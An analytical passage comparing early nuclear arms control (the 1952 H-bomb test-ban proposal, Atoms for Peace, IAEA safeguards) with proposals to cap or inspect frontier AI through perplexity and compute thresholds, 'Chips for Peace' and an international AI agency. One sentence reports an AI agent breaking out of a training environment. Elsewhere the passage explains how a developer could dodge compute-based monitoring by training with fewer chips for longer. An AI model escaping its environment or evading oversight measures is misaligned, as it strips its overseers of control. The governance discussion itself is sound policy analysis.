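In early 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design, in which radiation from a fission bomb compresses a separate package of fusion fuel. The AEC scheduled the first full test for 1 November 1952 at Enewetak Atoll in the Marshall Islands.

That April Acheson set up a panel of consultants on disarmament. Oppenheimer chaired it, and the other members were Bush, Allen Dulles of the CIA, John Dickey, the president of Dartmouth College, and Joseph Johnson of the Carnegie Endowment. Bundy was its secretary. In May the panel agreed to propose postponing the test and seeking a mutual ban on thermonuclear tests. It gave several reasons:

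- The test would take place three days before a presidential election and leave the next president with a more dangerous world that he had no say in.
- A success would show the Soviets that the bomb was possible and push them to match it.
- Radioactive debris might give them clues about the design.
- The United States and its allies had more targets suited to such a large bomb than the Soviet side had.
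- The American lead in fission bombs was large enough to make a delay affordable.

The proposed ban avoided the main difficulty of 1946, because neither country would have to open its territory. American aircraft had detected the Soviet test of 1949 by collecting radioactive dust outside Soviet borders, and a multi-megaton explosion would be much harder to hide. Nobody could rely on a hydrogen bomb without testing it, so a ban on tests would in effect stop both countries from developing the weapon while leaving scientists free to study the theory.

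Negotiators would still have had to define a thermonuclear test. Boosted fission bombs use some fusion, and the Soviet device of August 1953, which yielded about 400 kilotons, combined fusion with a great deal of fission. A limit on the size of an explosion would have been easier to check than a limit on how the bomb worked.

Paul Nitze, who had succeeded Kennan, argued against the ban. He thought the Soviets would use it to catch up and then break it. He doubted that detection from a distance would always work, and expected the Soviets to refuse inspectors if it stopped working. He also hoped that an American lead in hydrogen bombs would frighten them into a disarmament agreement. This last argument was weak, since Byrnes had hoped for something similar from the atomic bomb in 1945 and been disappointed. There was a real risk of a sudden Soviet test, but the United States would have detected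 the test and could have resumed its own preparations.

Officials showed little interest in a new approach. In September the State Department's *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons* (1952) described the American position in the United Nations disarmament talks as "unusually favorable". In October Acheson and Robert Lovett, the new secretary of defence, dismissed the proposal at the National Security Council, and Lovett suggested destroying the papers about it. Truman never saw the proposal. He would have accepted a short delay for technical reasons until after the election, but an AEC commissioner who flew to Enewetak found that the weather favoured the original date.

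The test went ahead on 1 November. Hewlett and Holl, in *A History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, put its yield at about 10 megatons, roughly 700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb and twice what planners had expected. The explosion destroyed the island where it took place. The device weighed about 80 tons and was not a usable weapon. Officials expected to need another 18 months to stockpile one. In January 1953 the panel submitted a final report calling for more candour about the arms race. The report helped prompt Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech.

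### Whether Washington missed an opportunity

Bundy thinks the two governments may have missed a great opportunity, since neither ever asked the other about an alternative. He had worked for the panel, so he was not a neutral judge. The historian Barton Bernstein raised the same possibility in the subtitle of a 1989 article on the panel, "A Missed Opportunity to Stop the H-Bomb?"

The dispute is partly about how much the United States would have risked by waiting. Strauss believed that if the Soviets had tested first, they might not have given the Americans time to catch up. York, a physicist who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, compared the two countries' actual tests and concluded that the United States, protected by its fission bombs, could have waited for a Soviet thermonuclear test and still matched the Soviet programme. Bundy accepts York's technical argument but thinks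 no president could have survived the political damage of coming second.

The Soviet evidence suggests that American restraint would not have stopped the Soviet programme. Holloway's history of the programme shows that its scientists were studying thermonuclear weapons by 1946, and that Andrei Sakharov devised his first design in 1948, well before Truman's decision. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and Beria would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have pressed on either way.

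This is strong evidence against the majority's 1949 plan, which depended on setting an example, but weaker evidence against a mutual ban that either country could check. Stalin might still have refused such a ban, because it would have left the United States with many more fission bombs. But he died in March 1953, four months after the test, so postponing the test by half a year would have put the offer before new leaders in both countries. They might have refused too, but asking would have delayed the test by a few months, during which the United States had a large lead in fission bombs.

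### Proposals to stop or slow AI at a threshold

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders opposed trying to stop superintelligence. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping it would take something like global surveillance and might fail even then. The company has since moved towards limits, though not a prohibition. In September 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had a shared set of safety standards (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI*, 2026). In November he proposed industry-wide limits (Stanciuc, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, 2026).

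OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, sets out the wider proposal, in which developers would agree how far AI may exceed human ability and would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. In a passage quoted by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the company does not say where that threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the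 rules.

Pachocki suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text before its developer trains it for particular tasks. A model's loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to each piece of text that actually came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to that loss. A model with a perplexity of 8 is about as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely continuations. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a minimum perplexity that developers agreed on.

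In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December. Kaplan published the company's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to write code, solve problems and behave well. A limit on perplexity would therefore push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Developers could also use the time to find better ways of training models.

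Perplexity can miss large differences in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that downloadable reasoning models of equal perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best downloadable models did overall. If the same held for the leading companies, progress that now takes one year would take nearly two under a cap based on perplexity, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 2.9 years. That probably overstates the slowdown, because companies would put more effort into methods the cap did not cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several, which seems about right.

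AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes a longer delay. In its "Plan A", a recommendation in the form of a scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and the world puts off superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders and advance slowly together. Miotti (2026) argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should ban superintelligence now rather than wait for another warning.

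### What could play the part of the visible test

The 1952 proposal relied on the fact that a country had to test a hydrogen bomb to have a dependable weapon, and that other countries could detect the test without its permission. AI development has no event that is both necessary and detectable in this way.

| Event | Could a developer avoid it? | What could outsiders see without its consent? |
|---|---|---|
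| Thermonuclear test | Not if it wanted a reliable bomb | Radioactive debris beyond its borders |
| Very large training run | Partly, through better methods or more reinforcement learning | Data centres and their power use, but not what the chips are doing |
| Crossing a perplexity limit | Not if perplexity is the limit, but it could gain ability in other ways | Nothing reliable |
| Public release | Yes, by using the model only inside the company | The model's abilities, after the developer already has them |

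A large training run is the closest match in AI to a hydrogen bomb test, which is why several proposals would limit computing power. But while a 10-megaton explosion is clearly not civilian work, a data centre training a new model may look much like one serving customers.

Outsiders therefore need access to the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how developers divide their computing power. Anthropic also plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Plan A would go much further by publishing all AI research. Both approaches could reveal more than a perplexity score, but they depend on continued access, whereas the panel designed its test ban to work without it.

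### Arguments for and against a limit

Supporters of a shared limit argue that anyone who stops alone loses ground to competitors. According to Constantin, OpenAI halted work on its strongest models in September when an agent broke out of a training environment, and the company says the pause hurt it competitively. The AI Futures Project expects that no developer will have a large enough lead to slow down alone, and that a race would end with humans losing control or a very small group gaining it. These are reasons to seek a mutual agreement rather than rely on one company's example. Truman's advisers mistakenly treated the failure of unilateral restraint as if it ruled out such an agreement.

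A limit on AI would also give up more than a ban on the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee could find no civilian use for the Super, while more capable AI could speed up medical and scientific research. Altman and his co-authors made this argument in 2023, adding that superintelligence gets cheaper to build each year and attracts more developers. OpenAI's adjustable limits address the lost benefits by allowing progress once safeguards are ready. They do not address the falling cost and growing number of developers, because a limit that covers a few companies today might have to cover hundreds later.

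Nitze's worry about a rival catching up also applies to AI. A developer could improve its methods while staying below the limit, then cross it quickly. The AI Futures Project accepts that others will catch up, and even wants them to, because it considers a single leader dangerous. A government that sees its lead as protection would find that hard to accept, as Washington did in 1952.

Even a prohibition, which seems simpler than a series of thresholds, needs a definition that inspectors can apply before anyone builds the system. AI already exceeds most people at some tasks and falls short at others, so it may approach superintelligence without any single step that everyone recognises. Governments could set the limit well below the dangerous level, but they would then give up more of the benefits.

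In 1952 the United States was also protected against Soviet cheating, because its fission bombs could deter an attack while it built its own hydrogen bomb. An AI developer that kept to an agreement might have no such protection against a rival with superintelligence. Plan A tries to provide such protection through what the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction", in which countries could destroy one another's AI computing capacity. This would work only if they discovered the cheating before the rival had copied its model elsewhere or used it to defend itself.

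## Atoms for Peace and the founding of the IAEA

Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, less than three months after the first hydrogen bomb test. On 8 December he proposed to the UN General Assembly that governments with nuclear material give some of it to an international agency for peaceful use. Governments founded that agency, the IAEA, within four years. His proposal succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed, largely because it required so little of the countries that had bombs. For the same reason, the agency could not shrink their stockpiles, which was the main job Eisenhower had in mind for it.

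### The proposed bank of fissile material

According to the IAEA, Eisenhower originally planned to talk about nuclear fears, and much of his speech still dealt with them. He said that the United States had carried out 42 test explosions, and that knowledge of the weapons, then held by a few nations, would eventually reach others, "possibly all others". He then made the proposal that *Atoms for Peace* is remembered for (Eisenhower, 1953). The governments "principally involved" would make ongoing contributions of natural uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to an international agency. The agency would guard this "bank" and allocate the material to farming, medicine and electricity generation in "power-starved areas".

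Eisenhower expected the first contributions of nuclear material to be small, but governments could begin without the "irritations and mutual suspicions" that came with any attempt at worldwide inspection. The agency would only have to measure what donors delivered. It would not have to inspect what they had kept, which the Soviet Union had resisted in 1946.

David Fischer, who helped negotiate the agency's Statute, writes in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997) that the military purpose of the contributions was to draw down American and Soviet stocks until neither country had enough for a knock-out blow against the other.

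The plan suited the country with the larger stock of fissile material. If the leader had 1,000 kilograms, the follower had 200, and each gave 100, the leader would lose a tenth of its stock and the follower would lose half. Eisenhower wrote in his diary two days after the speech that the United States could give two or three times as much as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position.

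The bank could also shrink a country's stockpile only if the country contributed material faster than it produced more, and the proposal did not limit production. By Fischer's figures, the American arsenal grew from 1,200 warheads in 1952 to 18,700 in 1960, and the Soviet arsenal from 50 to 1,700.

Eisenhower had motives besides disarmament. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?*, writes that he presented the plan as a way to share civilian technology and stop weapons from spreading. She thinks it was also an attempt to legitimise nuclear technology despite its risks, draw public attention away from its military side and shape the new world order. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International goes further, saying the programme gave political cover to the largest nuclear build-up in American history.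 The warhead figures are consistent with that charge, but they do not show that Eisenhower was insincere. He may have wanted smaller stockpiles but been unwilling to stop building before the Soviet Union did.

### The Soviet response

The United States sent the Soviet government an outline of the agency on 19 March 1954. The Soviets replied that countries should first renounce nuclear weapons, as Gromyko had proposed in 1946. Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, also pointed out that peaceful reactors could increase the production of weapons, since they make plutonium. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, doubted this, and his adviser Gerard Smith had to explain that Molotov was better informed. Smith recalled that when the Soviets asked how the United States would stop weapons material from spreading, the best answer the Americans had was that "ways could be found".

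On 1 May the United States told the Soviet Union that it would set up the agency with or without Soviet participation. But the Americans saw little point in handing over their own nuclear material if the Soviet Union gave none. In November Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the United Nations, suggested that the agency might act as a "clearing house", arranging transfers of material between countries without holding any itself.

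The Soviet Union agreed in September 1954 to discuss peaceful uses separately from disarmament. On 18 July 1955 it joined the negotiations and promised the agency 50 kilograms of uranium-235. According to *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, Moscow saw a chance for political influence and scientific collaboration, and did not want the United States to dominate peaceful atomic energy worldwide. Stalin's death also helped. Fischer thinks such an agreement would have been inconceivable during Stalin's last years.

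By 1955 the Soviet Union also had more to lose by staying out. The Baruch Plan could not work without the Soviet Union, so a Soviet refusal was enough to stop it. A refusal in 1955 would only have left the Americans to write the rules and choose the customers. Because the Soviet Union now had its own bombs, joining an agency for peaceful uses no longer meant accepting an American monopoly.

### From eight negotiating countries to eighty-two

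The Statute began as a Western document. Britain produced a first text in December 1954, and the United States responded with its own. The two then negotiated with France, Canada and four countries important as uranium producers: Australia, Belgium, Portugal and South Africa. In August 1955 the eight sent their draft to every member of the United Nations and its specialised agencies. Under the draft, a member's only firm obligation would be to pay its share of the agency's running costs. It would have to accept inspection only if it took the agency's help.

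That same month, about 1,500 delegates met in Geneva for the first United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Governments competed to declassify their research. France even published the chemistry for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel, and afterwards the main remaining secrets were how to enrich uranium and how to build the bomb. The conference convinced many countries that they could have nuclear power soon, so they took more interest in an agency that might help them get it.

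American officials realised rather late that promoting nuclear technology would make it harder to control. Their experts estimated that watching one medium-sized chemical plant would take 40 full-time inspectors. John Hall of the AEC considered whether the United States should therefore give up Atoms for Peace and concluded that it should not, because suppliers less worried about weapons would take over the market. This was a reasonable argument for attaching conditions to American help, but a weaker one for moving so fast, since the United States had itself proposed the conference at which so many secrets came out.

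Brazil, Czechoslovakia, India and the Soviet Union joined the eight in Washington from 27 February to 18 April 1956, and the twelve wrote most of the final text. Eighty-two countries then met in New York on 20 September. Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), two American participants, report in *Atoms for Peace* that every country there supported the result. Seventy signed on 26 October, three days before Israel invaded Egypt in the Suez crisis.

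The Statute needed 18 ratifications, including three from among the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. It came into force on 29 July 1957. Canada and France deposited their ratifications that day, according to the copy registered with the United Nations (1957).

### Seats on the Board

The drafters gave most of the agency's power to a Board of Governors. The annual General Conference of all members could reject the budget but not rewrite it, and the Board alone would approve safeguards and judge whether a country had broken them. Countries therefore cared a great deal about who sat on the Board.

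The negotiators considered giving more votes to larger contributors, but could not agree how to compare a kilogram of uranium with the services of an engineer. They also rejected naming permanent members, because nobody could say which countries would lead in twenty years. India proposed the formula they adopted, which divided the world into eight regions:

| Seats | Who would hold them | Countries expected in 1956 |
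|---|---|---|
| 5 | The most advanced countries in atomic technology | United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, Canada |
| 5 | The most advanced country in each region without one of those five | Brazil, India, South Africa, Japan, Australia |
| 2 | Other uranium producers, taking turns in pairs | Belgium and Portugal; Czechoslovakia and Poland |
| 1 | A supplier of technical assistance | Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden in turn |
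| 10 | Members elected by the General Conference | Open |

The formula favored the twelve countries that negotiated it. Nine could expect a seat for as long as they kept their technical lead, and the other three would have one every second year. In New York, Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria proposed an amendment to give Africa and the Middle East more seats, but it failed on a tie, 26 votes to 26. The twelve did agree that members could consider reviewing the Statute after five years. Bechhoefer and Stein also report that all six elected places on the commission preparing the agency's first meetings went to Asian, African and Latin American countries.

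Members later enlarged the Board to 35, but it still gives seats to the most advanced countries and to the leading country in each region. This system has lasted partly because the rules name no countries, so a rising nuclear power can gain a seat without an amendment.

### India's objections to safeguards

Safeguards took up about half of the debate in New York. The United States wanted the agency to have the same rights that it was writing into its own agreements with countries it helped. India led the opposition, and its delegation included Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran its atomic programme. It had three main objections:

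- The agency and each country should settle the safeguards in their own agreement, which could be weaker than the Statute's list.
- Inspectors should track only the fissile material that the agency supplied. They should not track natural uranium, or the plutonium that a reactor made from it.
- Countries should be able to keep their plutonium under safeguards. The draft let the agency decide what happened to it.

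India argued that the rules would be unfair because a country with its own uranium could do as it liked, while one that accepted help would face inspections of each new generation of nuclear material forever. Bhabha complained that "23 gentlemen in Vienna" could dominate the countries they assisted. The Soviet Union supported him and said that controls on recipients alone violated their sovereignty. Many developing countries feared that safeguards would divide the world into atomic "haves" and "have-nots", according to the University of Vienna's *The IAEA's Early History*.

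The complaint about fairness was hard to answer because the countries with bombs would be inspecting everyone except themselves. But reactors had little use for plutonium in 1956, so under India's second and third proposals, countries would have built up stocks of bomb material that they could seize whenever they chose.

France and Switzerland helped find a compromise. Inspectors would track natural uranium as well as fissile material. A country could keep as much plutonium as it needed for research and reactors it had or was building. It would deposit the rest with the agency, which would have to return it promptly when the country had a peaceful use for it.

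India also suggested that a country with a military programme should get no help at all, because material from the agency would free the country's own material for bombs. Inspecting the agency's material would not prevent this, and nobody resolved the problem.

The delegates also did not agree on what a "military purpose" was. France wanted the term to cover only nuclear explosions and radioactive poisons, which would have let a country use the agency's fuel in a submarine. France withdrew the proposal, and the Statute does not define the term.

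Thailand added a seemingly minor clause that let a country ask for safeguards on any of its own atomic activities. Some delegates thought this naive because they could not imagine a government volunteering for inspection. The clause later gave the agency a legal basis for inspecting members of the NPT.

### What the Statute allows

Under Article II of its current Statute, the IAEA should "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity. It should also ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its help for a military purpose.

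Article III of the IAEA's statute allows the agency to support research, supply materials and equipment, train scientists, spread information and set safety standards. The agency can also apply safeguards to its own projects, to deals between countries if they ask, and to a single country's nuclear activities if that country asks.

Under the safeguards in Article XII, the agency may examine a plant's design, require records and reports, and approve the method for extracting plutonium. Its inspectors have access "at all times to all places and data" needed to account for the safeguarded material. These powers were remarkable for 1957, but they did not include the right to search elsewhere in a country for a secret plant.

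If inspectors find a breach, the agency follows these steps:

1. The inspectors tell the Director General, who passes their report to the Board.
2. If the Board agrees that there has been a breach, it tells the country to correct it at once. It also informs all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.
3. If the country does not comply within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off assistance and ask for materials and equipment back.
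4. The General Conference can suspend a country that persistently breaks the rules, by a two-thirds vote and on the Board's recommendation.

Bechhoefer and Stein saw that the agency could recover misused material only if the offender cooperated. Stronger action was up to the Security Council, where the permanent members kept their vetoes. The table shows how much less the Statute required than the 1946 plan would have.

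| | Baruch Plan | IAEA Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | An international authority owns fissile material and manages the plants that make it | Countries keep their plants; the agency may hold what they give it |
| Who must accept inspection | Every member | Countries that take the agency's help or ask for safeguards |
| Existing bombs | The United States disposes of them once controls work | Not covered |
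| Serious breaches | Set penalties with no veto | A report to a Security Council with vetoes, then possible loss of help if the country does not correct the breach |

Röhrlich observes that governments generally adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. The Statute fits this pattern, since the two superpowers gave up almost nothing and both gained from keeping other countries' programmes peaceful.

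### An almost empty bank

The United States promised the agency 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 and offered to match what others gave before July 1960. The Soviet Union promised 50 kilograms and Britain 20, so about 99 percent of the initial pledges came from the United States. In *Looking back* (1987), Fischer writes that by 1957 it was clear that the bank would not bring about disarmament. The bank also had few potential customers, because uranium was plentiful by then and competitive nuclear power was still years away.

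Countries that wanted reactors usually went straight to a supplier. The United States had signed cooperation agreements with 42 countries by the end of 1959, and the Soviet Union had signed 26 by 1968. Time magazine explained that the original idea of an agency was to free recipients from political commitments and donors from suspicion, but suppliers wanted those commitments. Senator John Pastore warned that if the Soviet Union was first to bring atomic energy to Asia, "we shall have lost the battle". Many members of Congress also preferred to choose for themselves who received American material.

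The American agreements provided for inspections by the United States, which expected to hand most of them over to the IAEA eventually. The Soviet Union asked its customers to promise peaceful use and return the spent fuel, but did not inspect them. A buyer that disliked one supplier's conditions could therefore look for another supplier.

The IAEA first applied safeguards in 1959, when Canada supplied about three tonnes of natural uranium through the agency for a Japanese research reactor. In 1961 the Board approved the first general safeguards system, which covered only reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat. Inspectors made their first visit in 1962, to a small research reactor in Norway.

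Cold War politics slowed the IAEA's work. The UN official Ralph Bunche remarked that the Cold War raged more fiercely in the agency's boardroom than at the United Nations. The agency worked on training, technical assistance and radioisotopes for medicine and farming, which many poorer countries had wanted from the start, according to the Toynbee Prize Foundation's (2024) review of Röhrlich's book. Safeguards became more important after 1963, when American and Soviet views on them began to converge.

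### Whether sharing spread the bomb

India's programme is the clearest case of peaceful nuclear assistance leading to a bomb. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply the CIRUS research reactor, and the United States provided the heavy water it needed. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but neither supplier required inspections. CIRUS started up in 1960. It ran on natural uranium, which India could produce itself, and made plutonium well suited to weapons. India then built its own plant to extract the plutonium, using methods that had become public in the 1950s.

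On 18 May 1974 India set off a device containing plutonium from CIRUS and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion". India claimed it had kept its promise of peaceful use because the promise had not ruled out explosions. Canada disagreed and ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries began to coordinate their rules in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

CIRUS shows that a peaceful reactor could shorten the route to a bomb. The IAEA's safeguards did not apply to it, so it is not evidence that they failed. India had very capable physicists who might have built a similar reactor later on their own. At most, Canada and the United States saved India time, and they got only a vague promise in return.

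In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to start a nuclear weapons programme and to finish one, especially if they also faced a security threat. Even training and research reactors seemed to have this effect. He argues that civilian help gives a country skilled people and equipment, which make a bomb cheaper to build and the country's leaders more confident of success.

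Matthew Kroenig, also writing in 2009, put more weight on what he called sensitive assistance, which meant helping a state design weapons or supplying it with large amounts of bomb material or with plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. Israel fits his account. According to Fischer, France decided at the time of the 1956 Suez crisis to give Israel the Dimona reactor and the technology to extract plutonium. This secret help between allies owed little to Atoms for Peace.

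Nicholas Miller challenged the wider link in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), finding that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire the bomb. Such a programme increases a country's technical ability, but it also attracts foreign attention and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. This does not directly contradict Fuhrmann, because he counted cooperation agreements and Miller studied power programmes.

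Cause and effect are hard to separate here. A government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for a reactor, so some of the pattern Fuhrmann found could reflect the buyers' intentions. Also, only seven more countries have built nuclear weapons since 1957, so a few unusual cases can strongly affect the statistics. There is good evidence that nuclear assistance made bombs easier to build, particularly when it included plutonium extraction or came without inspections, but much weaker evidence that it made governments want them.

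Fischer defends Atoms for Peace by arguing that nobody could have stopped the technology from spreading and that only the United States was willing to lead in attaching controls. He is probably right about the long run. But a delay of five or ten years would have had some value, because the IAEA had no general safeguards system until 1961, after India's CIRUS reactor had started running.

### "Chips for Peace"

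Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, modelled his proposal "Chips for Peace" (2024) on Eisenhower's. As Hatz summarises it, participating countries would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing the benefits of AI widely, and working together to limit other countries' access to essential inputs, above all advanced chips.

The plan assumes that its members control something others cannot easily get elsewhere. This is more plausible for chips today than it was for uranium in 1957, because very few companies can make the most advanced chips. But the uranium shortage that Eisenhower's advisers took for granted disappeared within four years. Better Chinese chips, or ways of training models with less computing power, could weaken the members' position in the same way.

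It also assumes that suppliers will insist on the same conditions. American and Soviet suppliers did not in the 1950s, because each side cared more about winning friends than about strict safeguards. Rivalry would be weaker among the allies in O'Keefe's club, but their companies would still compete for sales.

A further assumption is that countries can share benefits without sharing dangerous capabilities. Eisenhower's agency managed this with medical isotopes, which are useless for making a bomb, but it was harder with reactors, which can produce plutonium for one. Some ways of sharing AI are also safer than others. A country that uses a model through the developer's servers gets much of the benefit, and the developer can withdraw access. A country that receives a large stock of chips can train or run whatever it likes, unless someone checks. The safest version of O'Keefe's bargain would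 therefore share access to models more freely than chips. Recipients might object, as India did, that this would leave them permanently dependent on their suppliers.

American policy came fairly close to the plan in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued a rule on global exports of AI chips. Close allies could buy freely, most other countries faced limits they could raise by accepting security conditions, and rivals such as China remained largely cut off. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. In July the President ordered officials to promote exports of complete packages of American AI technology. In December he said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue.

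With these decisions, the United States used chips to win customers, allies and money, much as it had used reactors after 1955. Any conditions on buyers were mostly meant to keep the chips away from unauthorised users. None of the decisions offered O'Keefe's bargain, in which countries get chips in return for regulating dangerous AI. The H200 decision also weakened the threat of exclusion, since China could buy powerful chips without joining anything. Washington will still restrict AI exports, as it did in June 2026 when the Commerce Department required export licences for some Anthropic models, but it has been doing so alone and case by case.

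### A dual mandate for AI

Harry Law and Lewis Ho ask in *Can a Dual Mandate Be a Model for the Global Governance of AI?* whether one international body could both promote AI and control it, as Article II requires the IAEA to do for atomic energy.

Technical assistance gave poorer countries a reason to belong to the IAEA while its safeguards were still weak, and it kept the agency going until the superpowers were ready to cooperate. Backovsky and Bryson, in *Going Nuclear?*, think the agency works well because it joins political and technical functions under a fairly independent staff. They argue that AI lacks a comparable body and that the United States has been wrong to resist one.

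Promotion can also undermine control, as it did at the AEC. The IAEA has a milder form of this conflict because it does not build weapons or own power reactors. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow reported in 2014 that countries receiving the agency's technical help with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons. Their finding has the same weakness as Fuhrmann's, since a country that wants a bomb may seek out that kind of help. An AI body could reduce the risk by focusing on help that adds little dangerous capability, such as training a country's own safety testers or paying for access to medical models.

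A dual mandate also assumes that the body will have something valuable to offer. The IAEA lost most of the reactor business to national suppliers and mainly provided training, isotopes and small research projects. An AI agency would start in a weaker position, because companies already sell their models almost everywhere and anyone can download Chinese ones. It could offer computing power to countries that cannot afford it, but only if governments with chips gave it some. If the United States keeps selling chips directly to the countries it favours, the agency could end up with nothing to share, as happened with the bank of nuclear material that Eisenhower proposed.

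## Proposals for an IAEA for AI, and what governments have set up

Most people who call for an IAEA for AI have the IAEA's inspectors in mind rather than its technical assistance. OpenAI's leaders made the best-known proposal in May 2023, and three weeks later the UN Secretary-General said he liked the idea. By December 2026 governments had set up a scientific panel and an international conference, and the United States and China had agreed to report AI incidents to each other, but governments had not created a body of inspectors.

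### What OpenAI's leaders proposed

Altman and colleagues wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. An international authority would oversee any project above a set threshold of capability or resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, demand audits and test whether developers met safety standards. It could also limit how widely a developer deployed a model and set the model's level of security.

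They suggested that companies first adopt some of the agency's future rules voluntarily, and that individual countries then put them into law. The agency would deal only with existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to each country. Models below the threshold would need no licence or audit.

This agency would be much stronger than the IAEA. The IAEA does not decide how many reactors a country may run, and countries are mostly free to ignore its safety standards. It does most of its work in countries without nuclear weapons. The United States and China, the two countries an AI agency would most need to inspect, choose which of their civilian plants to open to IAEA inspectors.

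### Guterres and later versions

On 12 June 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told reporters that he would be "favorable to the idea" of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, according to Global News. SBS reported that he also noted that only member states could create one. He could appoint advisers himself, however, and did so that October. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), considered an international AI agency but did not recommend setting one up yet. It proposed a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, both of which the General Assembly later created.

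The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, called for an international AI safety body in May 2023. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, repeated the call for The Elders a year later because countries' commitments at a summit in Seoul were only voluntary. In September 2026, she and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, wrote an appeal, *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, in which they argue that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI.

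Any member of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which Üzümcü used to lead, can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, and the accused country may not refuse. The IAEA's founders did not include such a power. But no member demanded a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the chemical weapons treaty, so it is hard to say how well one would work against a great power.

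In August 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an agency that would certify countries rather than companies. Each government would regulate its own developers, and international auditors would check the regulator, much as the UN's civil aviation agency audits national aviation authorities. Members would not sell AI chips to uncertified countries or buy products made with their AI. Fewer foreigners would need to enter companies, and members could punish a country without asking the Security Council. But the plan would work only if every country that sells chips enforced the ban, which is also the weak point of "Chips for Peace".

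### Why chips are the usual counterpart to uranium

Inspectors need something to count, and the IAEA counts nuclear material in "significant quantities". A significant quantity is roughly the amount a country would need for one bomb, which the IAEA sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Countries report what they have, and inspectors weigh and sample it to look for losses too large to be measurement errors.

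Girish Sastry and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that compute is the best thing to count in AI. They give four reasons:

- Large groups of chips are detectable, because they need big buildings, a lot of electricity and cooling.
- Chips are excludable, meaning that a supplier can keep them from someone.
- Compute is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and know how fast each one works.
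- Very few companies can make the most advanced chips.

Algorithms and data are much harder to control than chips, because anyone can copy them. Even critics of the nuclear comparison accept that few companies supply the most advanced chips. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of these chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

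The compute used in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by their useful speed and the length of the run. Suppose, to use invented but realistic numbers, that an agreement requires a licence for any run above 10²⁶ operations, and each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A developer with 100,000 chips would reach the limit in 29 days and need about 150 megawatts of power, as much as a small city. With 10,000 chips, it would take 290 days but need only 15 megawatts, which is not unusual for a large factory. A developer evading the licence requirement could therefore make a run less visible by using fewer chips for longer.

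### The tasks of an AI inspectorate

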